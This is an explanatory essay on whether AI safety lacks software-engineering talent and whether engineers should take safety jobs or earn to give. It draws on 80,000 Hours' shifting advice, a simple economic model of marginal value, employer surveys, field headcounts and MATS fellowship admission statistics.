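# Is AI safety short of computer-science talent, and should software engineers work on it or earn to give?

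## The choice and the argument behind it

AI safety is the technical, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. A software engineer can contribute through direct work, which means taking a job in AI safety. The alternative is earning to give, which means choosing or keeping a well-paid job and donating a substantial part of the income to fund other people's work. The best-known adviser on this choice is the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Since 2015 it has generally favoured direct work, arguing that AI safety lacks skilled people more than it lacks money.

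A university computer science student once argued the opposite on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The student planned to go into software or machine learning and donate, because AI safety seemed to have too few jobs. Another user had put the total at about 70 in 2023, while some 600 people had applied to one round of a training programme. The student also supposed that most researchers in the field live on grants, which pay less than technology companies, so one tech salary might support several researchers who would otherwise have entered other fields. The student had heard that ideally only 15% of the movement would earn to give, and could not understand why.

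The replies did not settle the question. One person answered that the choice depends on whether the most important projects already have enough people and money. If the big foundations fund nearly everything worthwhile, the case for direct work is stronger. If they miss good projects, a donor can fund those, provided the donor can recognise them or trusts a fund to do so. Another person pointed to absorptive capacity, the number of new people a field can usefully employ in a given period. Only a limited number of AI safety organisations can take on engineers at all.

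### What the work consists of

In a 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours placed technical AI safety research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models. They might design a test of whether a model behaves safely, write the code, run it and then try to fix the problems they find. Theoretical researchers reason mathematically about how future systems might behave, and many spend their time proving theorems. Research leads propose projects and set direction, which requires judgement about which questions are worth asking. Contributors carry the projects out, and those on the empirical side need to be very good programmers. Empirical contributor is therefore the obvious role for a software engineer to start in, and many such jobs do not require a doctorate.

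Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build leading AI models, also employ teams that work on making them safe. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research do applied safety research, and METR, another nonprofit, studies what unauthorized actions AI models could take undetected inside the companies that made them. Governments also hire, for instance through the UK's AI Security Institute. Universities including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge have research groups, though they usually pay less than companies and nonprofits.

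Much of an engineer's work in these places is ordinary engineering. Experiments on very large models can cost millions of dollars, so an engineer who makes each run a little cheaper lets the team do more research on the same budget. Chris Olah of Anthropic has argued that a single systems specialist there could raise the company's efficiency by at least 10%. Other engineers keep models and results secure, or build the interfaces through which people supply training data. Some jobs are closer to standard software development. In 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security startup in Pittsburgh, advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer* at $180,000 to $220,000 a year to work on front-end and back-end development, databases, and connecting the product to the company's machine-learning research.

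An engineer at an AI company may end up doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, and the boundary between capabilities and safety work is often unclear. Because of this risk, 80,000 Hours tells readers to think carefully before joining a leading AI company.

### How the advice changed

Earning to give is an old idea. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told followers in the eighteenth century to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile management partly to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote. 80,000 Hours took up the concept in 2011. Its *Earning to give* currently defines the concept as taking a higher-paying job than one otherwise would, believing the job to be harmless or better, and donating a large share of the extra income (typically 20–50% of total salary) to highly effective organisations that are funding-constrained.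 A field is funding-constrained when suitable workers and projects are available but there is not enough money to pay for them.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, defended earning to give in a 2014 academic article. According to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, his test is whether someone in a well-paid job could cover the salary of one or more equally able charity workers. MacAskill thought they often could, because salaries differ enormously between careers. He also argued that money can go to any cause, and that a charity worker usually does only slightly more good than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

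Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, became the standard example of earning to give. In 2012 his job paid about $250,000. Giving away half left him $125,000, roughly twice the $65,000 that 80,000 Hours assumed a nonprofit chief executive earns. The donated half was almost enough to pay two such executives, though 80,000 Hours cautions that there may not have been two good ones in need of funding. Over 13 years Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about $2 million. In 2022 he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that aims to detect new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. He started by writing code and analysing data, and later led the project. *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, reports that he believes his work there does much more good than donating to it would, because the organisation seems far shorter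 of talent than of funding.

The advice had changed well before Kaufman did. In 2015 MacAskill wrote that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. He and three colleagues had each estimated what share of altruistic graduates of a good university who were open to any career should earn to give. The mean and median of their estimates were both 15%, the figure that puzzled the student.

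One reason for the choice was that the movement had already raised a lot of money, so each further dollar did less good. Another was comparative advantage, which MacAskill later illustrated with two imaginary people. Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, while Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane would donate more, but each of her papers costs $12,500 in lost donations, compared with about $16,700 for each of Joe's, so Jane should do the research and Joe should earn to give. On this view, a high salary is not enough to justify earning to give, since the same person may have an even greater advantage in doing the work directly.

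Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, took the argument further that year in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Todd called a cause talent-constrained if adding one paid worker with a particular skill would bring much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had won large grants and might not be able to fill all the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, and 80,000 Hours' largest funder) had added $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay for safety research but did not think enough capable researchers existed. He thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire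 and few people were interested.

He also expected the gap to widen. Many people earning to give had only just started high-paying careers, so their donations would grow about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. Todd saw nothing that would increase the supply of capable workers as quickly. Any donor can close a funding gap once somebody has found it, but building a trusted team takes years.

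There were exceptions, such as vegan advocacy charities, which had plenty of keen volunteers but no money to hire them. Todd also granted that it is harder to build a movement around talent gaps, because only people with the right skill can fill each one, and because it is much easier to give away 30% of an income than 30% of a working week.

Software engineers were a hard case because the effective altruism movement already had so many of them. A 2016 post, *Is the community short of software engineers after all*, described a hiring round in which the choice seemed to be between an experienced engineer from outside the movement and a member with less than a year's experience. Perhaps the skill was so useful that even a large supply fell short. Or perhaps experienced members preferred to keep donating, because they thought it did more good or because switching would require too great a sacrifice.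 One engineer who replied was living on about $40,000 a year, donating about $50,000, and often annoyed that the job did so little good.

The blog essay *The career and the community* (2019) recounts how the message to these people changed. They were first told that the movement lacked money, and then that it lacked talent. After capable graduates had failed to find jobs, 80,000 Hours published a correction, writing that the movement lacked certain specific skills.

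Even so, 80,000 Hours ranked direct work above donating when it reviewed software engineering as a career, at a time when GPT-3 was a leading language model. According to EA Forum's *Software engineering* page, it rated the career "sometimes recommended" and thought the most promising option was direct work on AI safety or at other highly effective organisations, which was probably worth more than the donations an engineer could make. It held this view even for engineers who could earn very high salaries. New engineers at Google then started on around $180,000, and successful ones could pass $500,000 within a few years. Its main evidence was that employers reported real difficulty hiring extremely good engineers who also believed in the mission. It said applicants did not need a background in machine learning, and that anyone who could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or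 fix a bug in one, with a few weeks' work could probably apply straight away.

By 2026, 80,000 Hours still ranked the options in the same order, but its emphasis had shifted. In 2025 it had decided to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), which it thinks companies could plausibly build by 2030. Its list of career reviews now opens with eight AI-focused paths and puts earning to give under "Other top paths". The 2026 guide describes earning to give as "mostly" a baseline. It says many people could do a lot of good this way, "on the scale of saving 100 lives or more", but most readers could do more by some other route. 80,000 Hours still usually recommends earning to give to people who suit a high-earning career and no other high-impact one, and it looks better for problems that are especially short of funds.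 Anyone torn between working for a particular employer and donating to it could ask which the employer would prefer.

80,000 Hours no longer treats programmers as the people AI safety obviously lacks. In *AI safety needs more than engineers* (April 2026), 80,000 Hours writer Avital describes meeting people who had left technical roles for communications, policy, operations or fieldbuilding (recruiting and training others for the field) because they thought that work was more needed. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), also from 80,000 Hours, names research management as a substantial bottleneck. A third piece, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, describes organisations that have growing access to philanthropic money but struggle to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and recruiting leads.

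### The argument in five premises

Behind the advice to engineers lies an argument that its advocates seldom set out in full. It needs five premises:

1. The value of joining a field depends on what the field is shortest of.
2. AI safety is shorter of people than of money.
3. The missing people include those with computer-science skills.
4. This engineer could fill such a gap without merely displacing someone else.
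5. Doing so beats both the engineer's donations and work on another problem.

If all five hold, the engineer should take a job in AI safety.

Premise 1 is about marginal value, which is what one more worker or dollar adds, given what is already there. If a field has money in the bank but can't fill its posts, another donation adds little and a qualified recruit adds a lot. The reverse is true in a field that lacks the money to hire good applicants.

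Premise 2 can be true while premise 3 is false. AI safety might have money to spare and badly need research managers, while engineers compete for every opening. An engineer would then have no gap to fill.

Premise 4 concerns the individual. An employer who hires one engineer turns away the next-best candidate, so the engineer's contribution is the difference between what the two would achieve in the job, adjusted for whatever the other candidate does instead. This problem is usually called replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the work if this person had not taken the job. In 2014 MacAskill used it to argue for donating, because a charity could usually find another worker almost as good. Todd said his own examples of talent gaps had already allowed for it.

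Premise 5 can fail even when the other four hold. An engineer with a large enough salary might pay for several good researchers who would otherwise go without funding. Or the same skills might do more good on a different problem, as Kaufman judged when he chose pandemic detection. Much depends on personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to perform in a role compared with others who might hold it.

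The student in effect rejected premises 2 and 4. So many people were applying for so few places that one more applicant seemed unlikely to make much difference. The student also believed that some researchers would enter the field only if a donor funded them.

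## What it means for a field to be short of talent

Premise 1 is that the value of joining a field depends on what the field is shortest of. Effective Altruism Concepts explains the idea with two invented organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A is short of people. It has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B is short of money, because it has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and can't afford the capable people who have written in asking for work. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two, and working out which they need more takes some arithmetic.

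### A model with two inputs

Let Y stand for the useful work a field does in a year, L for its number of workers, and M for the money it spends on everything except salaries, such as computing and offices. A worker's marginal value is then the rise in Y when L grows by one and M stays the same, and a dollar's is the reverse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

Y = L^0.6 × M^0.4

One more worker then adds 0.6 × Y/L, and one more dollar adds 0.4 × Y/M. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the value of one more worker in dollars, 1.5 × M/L. With 2,000 workers and $1 billion, M/L is $500,000, so the field would gain as much from one more worker as from an extra $750,000.

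If the money doubles to $2 billion, a worker becomes worth $1.5 million. If the number of workers doubles instead, the figure drops to $375,000. A worker's value changes in both cases, even though nobody's ability has, because it depends on how much money there is for the worker to use. A large new funder can therefore create a shortage of people very quickly.

At a salary of $150,000, the invented field is talent-constrained in Todd's sense, because one more worker adds far more than another $150,000 in funding would. It would remain so until its non-salary budget fell to $200 million.

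The same field can also be short of funding. If suitable people are waiting for funded posts, a donor who pays one salary of $150,000 adds a worker worth $750,000, and donating looks excellent. If nobody suitable is waiting, the same donation can't add that worker, at least not soon. So a high value per worker favours direct work over donating only where donations can't readily bring in more workers.

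The model also assumes that money can partly make up for missing people. In some work, money can replace people completely. If $200,000 of software and computing always did the work of one person, a worker would be worth $200,000 however rich the field became. In other work, people and money are needed in fixed proportion. If every researcher needs exactly $500,000 of computing, 2,000 researchers use up the whole $1 billion. Another $100 million would go unused until 200 more researchers arrived, and a cut of $100 million would leave 200 researchers without the computing they need. Describing a field as having a single "constraint" is most accurate in this last case.

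The model's biggest flaw is that it treats all workers as alike, which makes its average a poor guide to what an engineer would add. Suppose the 2,000 workers are 300 research leads and 1,700 contributors, and each lead can supervise five contributors. The leads can supervise only 1,500, so 200 contributors already lack a supervisor. One more contributor would add nothing, even though the formula still gives $750,000, while one more lead would put five idle contributors to work.

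### Can either input be "the" constraint?

AI safety gets more done with either more money or more people, unlike a factory constrained by its slowest machine, where speeding up any other machine achieves nothing. Funders can also turn money into people by paying for recruitment and training. A foundation that valued a new researcher at $750,000, and could train one for $300,000, would move money from computing grants to training until the two figures matched. If funders did this well, the last dollar they spent on recruitment would achieve about as much as the last dollar they spent on anything else, and it would make little sense to call the field short of either talent or money.

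This objection is right that neither input is strictly the limit, but it assumes that funders can quickly exchange one for the other, and they often can't. Training a research lead takes years and takes up existing leads' time. Somebody also has to choose whom to train, which is why *Constraints on effective altruism* lists vetting and the ability to coordinate as limits alongside talent and funding. A gap between a worker's value and cost can therefore last a long time.

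Premise 1 holds in a weaker form. An engineer needs to compare how much one more person of a particular kind would add with what a donor could get for the same money, but doesn't need to know which input is scarcest overall.

### Pricing one worker

A worker's net value is the donation their employer would find as useful as a year of their work, minus their salary and the cost of managing them. The indifference value, R, is the engineer's net value minus that of the next-best candidate, or the engineer's full net value if the post would otherwise stay empty. R is thus the yearly donation the employer would accept in place of the engineer.

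Suppose the engineer could instead stay in a technology job and donate d dollars a year to the same employer. The employer gets the engineer's net value if the engineer takes the post, and the next-best candidate's net value plus d if the engineer donates. Direct work is therefore better for the employer when R exceeds d. An engineer with an R of $120,000 should take the post if the alternative is donating $60,000 a year, but should donate if the alternative is $150,000.

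A made-up example in 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) shows how much R depends on the other candidates. Three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Leaving salaries aside, their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and zero. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but has five times the net value. Even so, because the employer could hire the runner-up, R for the best candidate is just $40,000, which is less than many software engineers could donate.

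People in direct work can donate too, so d should be the difference between what the engineer would give in each job. Donors can also give to organisations other than the employer in question, and if one of them would do twice as much good with each dollar, R has to exceed 2d. How far replaceability lowers R depends on what the rejected candidate goes on to do.

80,000 Hours has used a definition close to this rule. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) called an organisation talent-constrained when people able to take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it that way than by earning to give. 80,000 Hours admitted that this definition works badly where the best potential recruits have low earning power. They could donate very little, so R exceeds d almost automatically, even at an employer with plenty of good applicants. The test is more demanding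 for software engineers because they can earn and donate more.

### Why not pay more?

If a recruit is worth much more to an employer than their salary, the employer could offer a higher salary. Vipul Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, described an organisation that would rather have one outstanding person than enough money to hire several people at its current rates, and asked why it didn't offer that money to the outstanding person. On this view, the "shortage" may just be a low wage. A reader's comment on the blog essay *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* similarly notes that people who can't find onions at 10 rupees a kilo say there are none at that price, not that there are no onions.

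Naik considered several explanations for why an employer that calls itself "talent-constrained" might not offer higher pay. The employer might be short of cash, but then "talent-constrained" is the wrong term. The right people might be extremely rare. Naik doubted this, because outstanding people won't apply to an organisation that has never advertised outstanding pay, and if no such people exist, the employer is wishing for something it can't have. Perhaps the best candidates ought to be willing to work for little, because demanding high pay suggests weak commitment. Large differences in pay might also damage morale, or funders might irrationally dislike high salaries.

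Some of the people who replied had done the hiring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, ranked morale first, then funders' attitudes, then rarity. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, agreed with that order. He admitted that he had resisted higher salaries, and thought in hindsight that the board had been right to overrule him twice. Another commenter asked whether the mathematician Terence Tao would leave a professorship for $10 million a year. Muehlhauser answered that a researcher needs a real interest in the problem, and that he knew of no star mathematician who wanted to do this work but was waiting for a higher salary.

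The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that employers lack people whose talent they can reliably recognise. Where one bad recruit can do great damage, an employer will reject many good candidates to avoid a bad one. A higher salary doesn't make the good ones easier to spot, and it may attract more impostors. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that paying one person more is expensive even if nobody cares about fairness, because colleagues learn what the employer is willing to pay and bargain harder.

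80,000 Hours later illustrated this last problem with an organisation that has ten equally paid staff and must raise everyone's pay by 10% to attract an eleventh. The ten raises add up to one full salary, so hiring the newcomer costs about twice what each colleague used to earn. In 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, one employer guessed that paying 50% more would win over about one candidate in ten and would increase total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need raises too. Another said that suitable people "just don't really exist".

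Jon Behar used a stricter definition in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*. He would call an employer talent-constrained only if it offers competitive pay and still can't reasonably easily find the people it needs. An employer that struggles to hire because it pays too little has a funding problem or is unwilling to spend. Low pay also deters senior applicants more than junior ones. A recent graduate gives up little income by joining a charity, while an experienced professional with a mortgage may give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. An employer that pays badly can therefore have many junior applicants and hardly any senior ones, which is roughly what effective altruism organisations were reporting.

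Naik's objection is stronger for software engineers than it was for MIRI's theorists. Muehlhauser himself pointed out that the world steadily produces programmers but does not train people for MIRI's kind of research. The market rate for programmers is well known, so when an ordinary engineering post stays empty, the cause is more likely to be low pay or overcautious hiring than a real scarcity of programmers. The replies to Naik are stronger for posts that also require research judgement or close knowledge of AI safety.

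### What employers said a recruit was worth

80,000 Hours tried to measure something like R directly. It surveyed 38 people in 2017, mostly senior staff at effective altruism organisations, and another survey in 2018 had 37 respondents, with the answers reported in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The 2018 respondents included people from MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, but also from groups working on global health and animal welfare, so neither survey covers AI safety alone.

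The key question in 2018 was how much money respondents would need "today" to be indifferent to a typical recent recruit, junior or senior, "having to stop working for you or anyone" for three years. The 2017 question was nearly the same. The median answer for a junior recruit rose from $250,000 in 2017 to $450,000 in 2018, and for a senior recruit from $1 million to $3 million. Answers varied widely: of the 27 people who valued a senior recruit in 2018, nine said $10 million or more, while a tenth said $380,000 or less.

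Spread over three years, the 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior recruit and $1 million a year for a senior one. These figures aren't R, so they don't show that direct work beats earning to give, even though few engineers could donate that much.

The question didn't tell respondents whether to subtract salary. Benjamin Todd thought the natural reading already accounted for both salary and day-to-day management, but 80,000 Hours conceded that it hadn't got people to consider the cost of staff time or of donors' money, which inflated the answers. The question also didn't mention the next-best candidate. It asked employers to imagine losing a colleague who would then be unable to do useful work anywhere else.

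The survey question also asked about people who had already proved themselves. By then, an employer has paid to find and train them and to try out other candidates who failed. Muehlhauser, who had since moved to Open Philanthropy, reported that even after a long application process, staff usually had to work alongside new research analysts for about two months to tell who suited the role. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who wrote the question, discussed the gap between past and future recruits in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value…* and said in the comments that the framing was "probably a mistake".

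Todd and a commenter disagreed about how much to deduct for hiring costs. Todd assumed that recruiting someone takes a month of senior time, worth five months of junior time, and so took about 14% off the three-year value of a junior recruit. The commenter replied that the right deduction could be far larger. If a recruit adds $1 million but uses senior staff time that would otherwise have produced $950,000, the employer gains only $50,000, whereas a donation uses none of that time. Todd agreed that people considering a job should work from a lower figure than the survey's, but thought employers had probably already allowed for some of these costs.

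Easy fundraising could distort the answers even further. An employer that can easily raise money has little use for more, so it would demand a huge sum before giving up even a moderately useful colleague. Its answer reflects how little it values extra money, but a donor can give to someone else. 80,000 Hours concluded in 2019 that the leaders it surveyed thought their recent recruits were very valuable, but told readers not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career. Most respondents had probably spent only a couple of minutes on the question.

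Two other questions avoided some of these problems. In 2017, 18 respondents estimated how much more good they would do with twice the funding, or with twice as many equally good applicants. Weighted by the size of each organisation, the averages were 28% for funding and 49% for applicants. The model's invented exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 would give 32% for doubling money and 52% for doubling workers, which is close to the leaders' estimates, although they were estimating the effect of more applicants, not more staff. In 2018, 18 people said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone capable of getting a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median was $2.5 million, which covers a whole career and assumes the person can get the job.

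80,000 Hours also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers either to create an applicant who outperforms the next-best one by as much as the employer's last recruit seemed to, or to give a sum of money to any organisations the employer names. In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) published answers to a simpler version from 25 people at a gathering of effective altruism leaders. They asked separately about getting the second choice instead of the first and about leaving the post empty.

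| Average compensation the employer would want | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| For losing a recent recruit for three years (2018) | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
| For leaving a post unfilled (2024) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| For getting the second choice instead of the first (2024) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

The bottom row is the closest anyone has come to measuring R, since either candidate would need a salary and a manager. The question specified no period, but if the person stays for three years, the averages come to about $30,000 a year for a junior post and $152,000 for a senior one. Direct work is therefore not automatically better than donating once the question allows for the runner-up. An engineer who could give the employer $50,000 a year would do more good by donating than by taking the average junior post, but more by working if the post were senior. A few large answers raise these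 averages, and some respondents told Moss and Sleegers that the questions were too hard. Most of the people surveyed worked on building the effective altruism movement, so an AI safety employer hiring engineers might answer quite differently.

### Specific skills instead of "talent"

By the time of the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours had begun to regret the phrase "talent gap". In November 2018 it published a list of nine misconceptions about the term, and in April 2019 it added notices to its old surveys warning that they might mislead anyone who hadn't read the list. Its main correction was that fields tend to lack people with specific skills rather than talent in general.

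80,000 Hours named four groups that the AI field needed: machine-learning researchers who understood safety, especially those able to do field-defining work; people who could run small nonprofits or academic institutes; policy experts with the standing to work in influential government positions; and researchers capable of "disentanglement", which means turning a vague problem into questions that others can work on. General software engineers weren't among them. In the 2018 survey, only four respondents said their own organisation would need more software developers over the next five years, while 20 named operations and 11 named expertise in machine learning or AI.

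The correction means that a shortage can be a reason to expect rejection. If an employer can't fill a post because it needs a rare combination of skills, the average capable reader is unlikely to have that combination. 80,000 Hours also warned that shortages can pass quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were drawing so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

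Meanwhile, people had acted on the looser message. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* is by a blogger who believed that organisations were desperate for researchers, and who had taken a year-long data science course and was about to study statistics to apply for research posts. The blogger then looked up hiring rounds and found that several employers had more good candidates than they could take.

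People still use the general word "talent". A survey of people at a 2026 summit reported that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. One reader of *Survey of AI safety* asked which talents it meant.

### Two awkward employers

An employer can have 500 applicants for an engineering post and still be talent-constrained. Suppose a manager would have to spend $100,000 worth of time on whoever gets the job, and the best applicant would produce only $90,000 of value. The employer is right to hire nobody, and another applicant much like the 500 would not help. Someone who could produce $300,000 of value for a salary of $150,000, with the same amount of management, would have an R of $50,000, since there is no acceptable runner-up to subtract.

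The same post could be empty for a different reason. Several of the 500 might be excellent, but the employer might lack a good way to identify them. Or the excellent ones might have turned the job down over pay, as in Naik's case. An engineer can therefore learn very little from a long list of applicants for an unfilled post until the employer explains why it rejected people.

An employer with money in the bank and no vacancies would gain little from another donation. It would also gain little from another worker, perhaps because its managers are fully occupied or it has no further projects worth starting. Judged by marginal value, it is neither talent-constrained nor funding-constrained. Yet it could count as talent-constrained under 80,000 Hours' definition, because extra money is worth so little to it that even a slightly useful worker would be worth more than a large donation. Comparing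 R with d gives a sensible answer here only if the donor counts what the money could do elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy came close to this in 2018. It received more than 100 strong applications for five research posts, gave trials to 17 people and hired five. It thought several of the people it rejected might excel there in future, but it had no capacity to take on more people.

Some AI safety employers have been short of money while others, at nearly the same time, have been short of people. Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had a strong pool of candidates but might not have the money to hire as many researchers as it thought best. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to grant about $1 billion for AI work in 2026 but was short of people to decide where the money should go.

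## How many people the field takes on

Premise 2 is that AI safety is shorter of people than of money. In its simplest form, this implies that employers hire nearly everyone who can do the work and still want more. The field has grown fast, but many more people try to join than it takes on. It is much harder to find out how many of them could do the work.

### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese listed the organisations that seemed to make a significant contribution, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess" at the number for each.

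McAleese used a fairly strict definition for AI companies, counting only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The count was 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40, and another thought the list omitted dozens of organisations. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would still be a few hundred people, although Olson may have had a wider range of jobs in mind.

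Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since the 2022 version of the count. If each update finds people who had already been in the field for years, the true total for 2025 could be 50–100% higher than the count, or between 1,650 and 2,200. But part of the increase comes from McAleese's newer method, which assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

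The same assumption makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's fitted curves show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Comparing the two total counts directly, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, gives about 40% a year. That is probably too high, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

There seems to be no careful count for 2026. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews the previous three years of writing on hiring in the field and lists a reliable headcount among the things still missing. If the field had between 1,100 and 2,200 people in September 2025 and grew by 21–40% over the next year, it would have had roughly 1,300 to 3,100 by September 2026.

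### Getting a fellowship

Most newcomers to AI safety research start with a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term training programme, usually with a mentor. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance alone, and technical fellowships bring the total above 20. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish a programme in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier.

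Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, typically accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. Joy Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites a guide for applicants that gives somewhat higher rates of 3–10% at selective full-time programmes and about 20% at part-time remote ones. According to the same guide, Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, which would be just over 30 people.

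But Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. At least a few policy and governance programmes did this despite having plenty of applications, and Zurek thought they might be struggling to find people who met the basic requirements.

MATS, which runs the largest technical fellowship, in Berkeley and London, has published an unusually full record of how it chooses. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) shows applications rising from 1,184 for its sixth cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows that tenth cohort, with seven duplicate applications removed:

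| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview or a work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Software engineering makes up only 10.5% of an applicant's score for empirical research, the track that most MATS applicants chose. Research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counts for half, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the projects they want to join.

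Once an applicant gets past the formula, the choice of mentor matters. MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors valued mathematics and research skills most, while those working on controlling and overseeing AI systems valued software engineering and soft skills.

### What the rejections show

Fellowships can each accept only 3% of their applicants without there being 33 capable people for every place, because one person can apply to several fellowships. If 1,000 people all applied to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship had 40 places, every fellowship would accept 4% of its applicants. But 400 of the 1,000 people would get in, as long as nobody took more than one place.

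Some applicants try several programmes, and *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one person's account of doing so in a single season. Some also reapply to the same programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had probably improved since their rejection, but those who came close the first time may also have been the most likely to reapply.

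Many rejected applicants probably weren't ready. Among those who reached the final stage at MATS, mentors almost never ranked the people with the lowest formula scores, so the two methods largely rule out the same people. MATS can't confirm that these rejections were right, because it can't observe how the people it rejected would have done.

Choosing among the stronger applicants is much less reliable. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares the applications of fellows in three earlier cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Everything in the application together explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in another and 26% in the third. MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

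As a rough calculation, suppose application scores explain 25% of the variation in real ability (a correlation of 0.5) and both follow a bell curve. A programme that accepts the top 6% by score would then admit only about a quarter of the best 6% of applicants. The true correlation is probably higher, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Their applications were all fairly strong, which makes the scores look less predictive than they are across all applicants. But even with a correlation of 0.7, the programme would reject about 60% of the best 6%.

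Coding tests have the same problem. For three cohorts, MATS found that applicants who did well on a CodeSignal coding test were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores were unrelated to mentors' ratings. Nearly everyone admitted may have programmed well enough that other things decided who did best, so the result doesn't show that programming ability is useless in a fellowship.

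MATS's waiting list is the clearest evidence that it turns good people away. Mentors thought 189 applicants worth ranking, but 63 of them got no offer, so MATS could have made 50% more offers without going beyond that group. Zurek suspects that the larger programmes also lose good people earlier in the process, because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Programmes with similar aims also look for different things, so someone rejected by one may suit another. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that an engineer is unsuited to AI safety, though a long series of rejections from programmes that looked at their actual work is stronger evidence.

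### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Zurek says these figures cover people who took part before 2025.

People described as working on AI safety may not have jobs at AI safety organisations. In MATS's follow-up of people who stayed on for an extension after a 2024 cohort, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate and 17% had not found employment. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes a similar variety of situations, including a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research from the programme, and a postdoctoral researcher working on something else who thought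 about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) in their spare time.

People who leave the field are also harder to trace, because they have less reason to answer a survey from their old fellowship or to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are best read as an upper bound.

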